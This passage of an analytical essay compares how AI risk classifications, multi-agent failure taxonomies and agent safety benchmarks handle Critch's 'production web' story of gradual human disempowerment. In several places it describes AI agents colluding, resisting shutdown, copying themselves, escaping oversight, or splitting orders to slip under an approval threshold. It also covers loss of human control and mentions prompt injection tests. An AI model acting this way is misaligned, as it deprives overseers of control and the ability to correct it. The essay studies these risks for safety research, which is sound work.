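Hammond and colleagues have more detailed proposals, four of which are especially relevant to the production web. The last two columns apply these four to Critch's plot, which Hammond and colleagues don't do.

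| Proposal | Examples in the report | How it could help | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure for agents | Identity numbers, shared protocols, ways to undo actions | Boards could check on their rivals | It also makes trade between machines easier |
| Restrictions | A human power to stop a system, automatic trading halts | Companies couldn't drop every human check | Countries may loosen the rules |
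| Liability | Holding people responsible for harm by agents | Dropping checks would become more expensive | Nobody can sue after extinction |
| Resilience | Systems that fail gradually instead of suddenly | People could survive a shutdown | Dependence may grow faster than preparation |

Infrastructure could reduce these risks or worsen them. Reliable identities would help a board find out whether a competitor had kept its promises, which matters because hidden cheating is one of the main obstacles to an agreement. But shared protocols also make it easier for AI systems to deal with each other, which speeds up rewiring. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to build protocols that make their agents more useful, but too few tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. Left to themselves, the companies might therefore help the web grow without giving people enough ways to watch it.

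Liability comes closest to lowering competitive pressure, but Hammond and colleagues see two difficulties with it. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. And if several agents caused the harm together, a court may not know how to divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which already exists in law, partly resolves the second difficulty by letting a victim recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible.

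The first difficulty is less serious in Critch's account, because the AI may have warned the board that its decisions would suffer. The bigger problem is that damages come after the harm, whereas a penalty would have to apply before any disaster. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, each gained 1 by dropping its human checks, and the added risk of disaster cost it only 0.5. A penalty of just over 0.5 would therefore remove the incentive to drop the checks, even though the added risk costs all the companies together $1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 500$. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the penalty would have to be just over 5. The policy could still fail, as in Version 1c, because a country without the penalty would attract the companies.

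Hammond and colleagues want society to adopt important multi-agent systems in a way that lets them fail gracefully. The production web's companies don't fail, but the same resilience would make it easier to turn them off, which governments can't do in version 1c. If a country made sure people could run enough of its farms, water supplies and power stations without the web, its government could order a shutdown with much less fear of famine.

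The report covers bargaining in more detail than the essay does. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that read each other's code or simulate each other before making a deal, as well as cryptographic proofs that could let a company show what software it had run without revealing private data. Such a proof might reassure a rival's board while protecting trade secrets. Most of these methods are still theoretical or limited to simple settings, and none would show that a director had thought about a decision before approving it.

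Critch thought an additional researcher would be more useful doing this kind of work than making AI systems easier to align, because technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want. One commenter on the essay traced the debate to a practical disagreement. Critch seemed to think that institutions could sometimes keep slightly misaligned systems safe through constant oversight, while Christiano thought it was nearly always easier to fix the misalignment. The report omits competitive pressure, which matters little if Christiano is right but determines whether oversight can last if Critch is right.

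### What a separate category makes possible

A category can be useful even if it captures only part of a story. Researchers can't run the production web as an experiment, but they can measure any preference a language model has for AI-written descriptions and try to reduce it, and a company could adopt their remedy whatever its view of extinction risk. Xu and colleagues did this research for hiring, and report that simple interventions based on models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than 60 per cent.

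Separate categories also make it easier to tell which part of the story is wrong. Someone who doubts that AI buyers will abandon human sellers can still believe that boards will fail to agree on human checks. Critch's stories combine the two claims, so a reader who finds one implausible may dismiss the rest.

Hammond and colleagues don't claim to have found every risk, and they acknowledge that they had to trade depth for breadth. Others can fill the gaps in their categories, and some of the report's own methods would be suitable. For example, they recommend using agent-based models, which simulate many interacting agents, to study how networks change.

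Researchers could use such a model to test whether a production web is really a robust agent-agnostic process. They could let simulated companies decide how much human approval to keep, then close the most automated ones, change which jobs disappear first, or give some companies different software. If human approval kept falling to the same level, that would support Critch's claim, at least within the simulated market. They could then vary the cost of approval or the penalty for dropping it to find how large a change would make the companies keep people in charge.

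## Do other risk classifications of 2025 and 2026 place the stories differently?

Other classifications have entries for some of what Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report leaves out, including competitive pressure and the slow loss of human control. The largest catalogue of AI risks splits the production web across several entries, and its coders filed Critch's 2023 version separately from the 2025 report. Lists of failures in teams of AI agents leave out nearly all of the story because they cover only one organisation at a time. The closest match is the "gradual disempowerment" argument, which appeared a few weeks before the 2025 report. It includes the story's boards and governments but doesn't depend on a self-contained network of companies.

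### A catalogue sorted by cause

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and sorts them in two ways. The first is by cause, using three questions that each allow one answer. The last column gives the answers for the production web.

| Question | Possible answers | Production web |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | Humans, AI, or "other" | Other |
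| Was the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional, or "other" | Unintentional |
| When does it happen? | Before deployment, after it, or "other" | After deployment |

"Other" in the first row includes harm that arises when people and AI systems interact. This fits the story because boards choose to automate and software then runs the companies, and neither step alone would cause the ending. The harm is unintentional because the boards expected higher output, not extinction.

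Only 2 per cent of the risks in the catalogue have this combination of answers. The most common combination, at 18 per cent, is deliberate harm by humans after deployment.

The coders attributed the risks in Critch and Russell's 2023 paper to humans or to AI, and none to "other", even though the paper's first type of risk is the one in which no single group is accountable. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, and that the classifications they collected rarely develop this idea. Searching under "other" is also a poor way to find such risks, because that category includes every case where the cause was unclear.

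### Four entries that could hold the story

The second sorting is by type of harm, with 24 entries in seven domains. Four of the entries each fit part of the plot.

"Competitive dynamics" seems the closest category, though the story fits the longer description in the supplement better than the definition. The definition describes AI developers or "state-like actors" whose race to build and deploy AI makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. But most of Critch's companies are in mining, construction and similar businesses, and their management software works extremely well. The longer description also covers companies that deploy AI. It quotes Critch and Russell on side effects such as "pollution, resource depletion, mental illness, misinformation, or injustice", and resource depletion is how everyone dies in the story.

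"Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI. The supplement adds that organisations may give up control to stay competitive or reduce costs, which is almost exactly what the boards do. But most of the description is about individuals, who might let AI choose their meals, careers and relationships. The societal harms it mentions are job losses and "a growing sense of helplessness", which are far less severe than extinction.

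"Governance failure" applies when regulation and oversight don't keep up with AI. It fits the auditors in version 1a well, but the governments in version 1c less well. The supplement attributes such failures to unclear liability, slow rule-making and companies that know more than their regulators, but the governments in 1c demand detailed reports and then loosen their rules to attract investment.

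The new entry "Multi-agent risks" follows the 2025 report closely and repeats its three failure modes and seven risk factors in the supplement. It therefore classifies the story as the report does, mostly as conflict if the boards' interests count and as something else if they don't. It also has the same gaps, though readers can look for competition and lost control elsewhere in the catalogue.

### Where the coders put it

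The coders assigned each risk to the single entry they thought most relevant, based on the original authors' wording. For the 2023 paper they used four entries: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. The published tables list entries by paper, so they don't directly show which of the four includes the production web.

By elimination, the supplement appears to place the production web under governance failure. It cites the 2023 paper under weapons for terrorism, under competitive dynamics for the side effects of profit-seeking, and under robustness for laboratory leaks and addictive products. These correspond to five of the paper's six types. That leaves one type, diffusion of responsibility, which contains the production web, and one entry, governance failure.

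That choice is defensible for a risk with no accountable owner, but it separates the story from the 2025 report, which the coders placed only under multi-agent risks. Someone who searches the catalogue for multi-agent risks will therefore find Hammond and colleagues but not Critch and Russell.

The order of events may explain this better than any judgement about the story. An earlier version of the catalogue, with 777 risks from 43 documents, already included the 2023 paper but had no entry for multi-agent risks. The coders may not have gone back to the paper after adding that entry. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes thanks to both Critch and Russell for feedback, but this doesn't show that they approved the coding.

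The production web story can look well covered or neglected, depending on which entry it is placed under. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to compare the 24 entries with a large collection of AI governance documents. Governance failure was among the entries covered by the most documents, and multi-agent risks were among those covered by the fewest.

Where a classification places the story also changes how severe it looks. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the harm that each of 24 entries might cause over five years. Competitive dynamics was among the five with the most severe expected harm. The experts also gave 18 entries at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. When they assumed that governments and companies would take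 practical, cost-effective precautions, five entries stayed above 10 per cent, and competitive dynamics was not among them.

This last result is mildly encouraging for efforts to reduce competitive pressure, but it is weak evidence about Critch's plot. The experts were judging a race to build and deploy AI over five years, and were not asked how hard it would be to persuade thousands of mines and factories to keep requiring human approval for decades.

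### Teams of agents inside one organisation

A second group of classifications starts from AI agents that companies already use. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025) studied records of agent teams doing tasks such as programming and mathematics. Their list, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of results. They also released about 1,600 labelled records of such teams.

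The failures are ordinary. An agent withholds a detail that another agent needs, or repeats a step it has already finished. A team of agents writes a chess program and checks that the code runs, but not that it follows the rules of chess.

Critch's companies would show very few of the failures that MAST lists. Their software finishes its work, shares what its partners need to know and closes deals quickly. The closest match is missing or incomplete verification, because the companies' boards stop checking their AI chief executives. But in MAST an agent skips a check that its designer wanted, and a better design can restore it. Critch's boards skip the check knowingly and would lose business if they restored it.

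Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote for companies and public bodies that want to assess such teams before using them. Their report, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, has six failure modes:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's mistake spreads to the others.
- Communication failures: agents misunderstand each other, lose information or talk in circles.
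- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail in the same way at the same time.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.
- Deficient theory of mind: agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or want.
- Mixed-motive dynamics: agents pursue sensible goals of their own and produce a bad result together.

The last of these closely resembles the production web in form. In Reid and colleagues' example, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that minimises the money tied up in unsold goods. The first orders three months of extra stock. The second delays the orders, so the first marks everything as critical. The second then requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out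 of some products, while both agents meet their targets.

The production web stories count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, because the agents have different goals. Reid and colleagues describe results of this kind as miscoordination, so comparing the two reports by their labels would mislead a reader.

The retailer can quickly resolve the conflict by giving both agents a common target, such as total profit, because it controls both. Reid and colleagues assume such control throughout and explicitly exclude open markets in which agents belong to different owners. They expect new strategic risks in those markets and leave them for later work.

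This boundary excludes both the setting and the cause of Critch's story. If 1,000 companies each followed the advice perfectly and found that their own agents worked well together, they could all pass their assessments and still drop human approval to keep up with each other. No single company could fix the problem by changing its own agents' targets, because the pressure comes from the other 999.

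More caution within each company wouldn't help either. Reid and colleagues recommend multiplying the failure rate observed in a simulation by a safety factor, because real conditions are messier. But if the simulation leaves out the rivals, the failure they cause never occurs in it. The observed rate of that failure is then zero, and multiplying it by any safety factor still gives zero.

One of their warnings does apply to the boards. They recommend introducing agents in stages, from simulations to a limited trial and then full use, but note that people often supervise a trial more closely than the finished system, which can hide problems that appear only later. In the story, the years of regular board meetings are like a long trial, so good results from those years are little evidence of how the software will behave once the meetings stop.

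Monoculture collapse is relevant too, because the companies run variants of one algorithm. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a test with four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

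So the companies in the web may struggle to get an independent second opinion. A worried board that asked another developer's AI to review its chief executive's plans might get the same mistaken reassurance. This could help explain why so few boards act in time, although the story's main explanation is that acting alone is expensive.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the institutions themselves. Kulveit also led the 2025 report's section on emergent agency, and his co-author David Krueger wrote the 2020 research agenda with Critch.

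They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. First, people have some explicit control over them through votes, purchases and ownership. Second, these systems need people to do the work, so they can't neglect them completely. As AI replaces human labour and thought, the second reason weakens, and explicit control alone may not be enough to keep these systems serving people.

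Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending influences what companies make. If AI does most of the work, less income goes to wages, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

Culture depends on people to create it, enjoy it and pass it on. An idea that badly harms everyone who holds it has trouble spreading, because too few people stay healthy enough to spread it. If AI systems write more of the stories and arguments, and also talk to each other, whether an idea spreads can depend less on how it affects people.

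States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Any of these groups can resist, and a government that loses all of them usually falls. A government would have less to fear from its citizens if its offices, its security forces and the companies it taxes were automated.

A state's incentives could reverse without anyone in government becoming less kind. Suppose the state taxes all income at 30 per cent and is considering a rule that would raise wages by 5 per cent and reduce the income of automated companies by 1 per cent.

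| | Before most automation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 60 |
| Income of automated companies | 400 | 1,940 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Change in revenue from the rule | +7.8 | −4.9 |

Before automation, the rule that helps workers also helps the treasury, but afterwards it costs the treasury money. The government is twice as rich by then and could easily afford the rule, but since it no longer gains from it, it has to want to help workers.

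Kulveit and colleagues expect the three systems to affect each other. Wealthy automated companies can buy political influence and persuasive media, and a government they influence is less likely to restrain them. People who lose power in one system therefore can't count on another to restore it. Version 1c contains a simple case, because the governments that might have controlled the companies have come to depend on them.

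This account keeps most of what the 2025 report omits. Boards, markets and governments are part of the mechanism, competition pushes them to rely on AI, and the harm is that people gradually lose influence. In this account, losing that influence permanently is an existential catastrophe even if people survive, so Critch's ending is one of several that the argument allows.

It leaves out the closed loop of industries, a group of companies that can survive without outside supplies. Disempowerment could occur even if automated companies still bought some things from people. It is also less precise than Critch's claim about RAAPs, because people's influence over society as a whole is hard to define.

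### Would people really lose their influence?

The objection that faithful AI advisers would warn people in time applies here as well as to Critch's stories. But good advice is less useful to people who have nothing left to bargain with. An adviser may correctly predict that wages will collapse, but a worker who threatens to strike only after the collapse is too late to prevent it. The objection is much more convincing for the early years, when people still have wages, votes and jobs that matter, though it then depends on whether they would act on a warning while their lives were improving.

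Another objection is that people can own the machines. Shareholders in automated companies don't need a wage, and pensioners already live on investments without anyone needing their labour. This would protect people with enough shares, for as long as states enforced their property rights. Many people own very little, so the likely result might be rule by a small group of owners. That would be terrible for most people, but it differs from the production web, where the owners die with everyone else.

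A third reason for doubt is that earlier machines replaced a great deal of human work, yet most people eventually became richer and gained political rights. But those machines left many tasks that only people could do, so employers and states still needed people. The disagreement is therefore about how completely AI will replace them. If people stay better than AI at even a few important jobs, they keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest if AI becomes a cheaper substitute for nearly everything people do.

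Slow change also makes the argument hard to test, because a society losing control and one sensibly delegating might look alike for years. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output separately from human labour's. This has the same weakness as counting human interactions, because people could be given a large share of income that someone could later take away.

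### Gradual loss of control as a separate risk

Other classifications of 2025 also distinguish slow loss of control from a sudden takeover. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in January 2025, separates "active" from "passive" loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems work to undermine human control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them properly, either because the systems are too fast or complex to follow or because people trust them too much.

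The production web story is mostly passive, but it has an active element at the end, when the companies' facilities are too well defended for anyone to close them. It also differs from the standard passive case because rivalry, rather than trust in the machines, keeps Critch's directors from stepping in.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists six catastrophic risks, including gradual loss of control, sudden loss of control and cyberattacks. It describes each risk on seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and maps the steps from the first hazard to the final harm. Such a map suits Critch's story better than a single label, because the story is a sequence of events. The map could have separate steps for the boards' failure to agree, the loss of outside suppliers and the failure of governments, each with its own remedy.

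### Does anyone test for such a failure?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests of how safely AI agents behave. It sorts the risks into ten categories, two of which come close to the production web.

The multi-agent risks category, which cites Hammond and colleagues, includes collusion, cascading failures, information leaks between agents, harmful group behaviour that nobody designed, and coordination failures. The autonomy and control category includes the loss of human oversight, which happens because people can't follow what an agent is doing, or because the agent copies itself, acquires resources or resists shutdown. Neither description includes an owner who relaxes supervision because a competitor has done so.

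The usual design of these tests would make that hard to detect. Li and colleagues found that the benchmarks are mostly sandboxed and constrained, and that many measure safety but not how useful the agent is. In Critch's story, the boards give up safety because it slows them down and loses them sales. A test that ignores usefulness can't show how strong that temptation is. A test of the story would also have to let the amount of human supervision vary and measure it, since fixing the amount rules out the failure in advance.

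Good scores on existing tests are weak evidence that a model is safe from untested risks. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, and agents that break implicit rules to reach a goal. They then measured how well the four rankings agreed, using a statistic that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, which could easily occur by chance. If a model's rank on one kind of safety predicts so little about its rank on another, it probably predicts even less about what an economy full of such models would do.

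The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced proposals for governing multi-agent AI on 2 September 2026. They came out of a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The foundation wants better tests of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence. It also proposes standard identities for agents, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, reporting of incidents before they spread, and incentives such as liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

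Incident reports would be of little use against the production web, because most of the story contains no incident to report. Automatic containment has a similar weakness, since someone must first decide what counts as a sign of danger. A steady fall in human approvals could be one, but only if the monitor's designers were looking for it.

The incentives are more promising. A government that bought only from companies with human checks would give them a reason to keep those checks, and an insurer could charge companies without them more. Both incentives would take effect before any harm occurred, but like a penalty for dropping the checks, they could fail if companies moved to countries with easier rules.

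The table compares where the story would go in each scheme.

| Scheme | Closest entry | What the entry requires | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, as coded | Governance failure | Rules and oversight that lag behind AI | Why the companies automate |
| Slattery and colleagues, other candidates | Competitive dynamics; loss of human agency; multi-agent risks | A race to deploy AI; delegated decisions; interacting AI agents | The link between the three |
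| Reid and colleagues | Mixed-motive dynamics | Competing goals under one owner | Rival owners |
| Cemri and colleagues | Missing or incomplete verification | An agent team that fails its task | Teams that succeed and still cause harm |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that need people less and less | The self-sufficient network |
| Li and colleagues | Multi-agent risks; autonomy and control | Agents that interact badly or escape oversight | Owners who give up oversight to compete |
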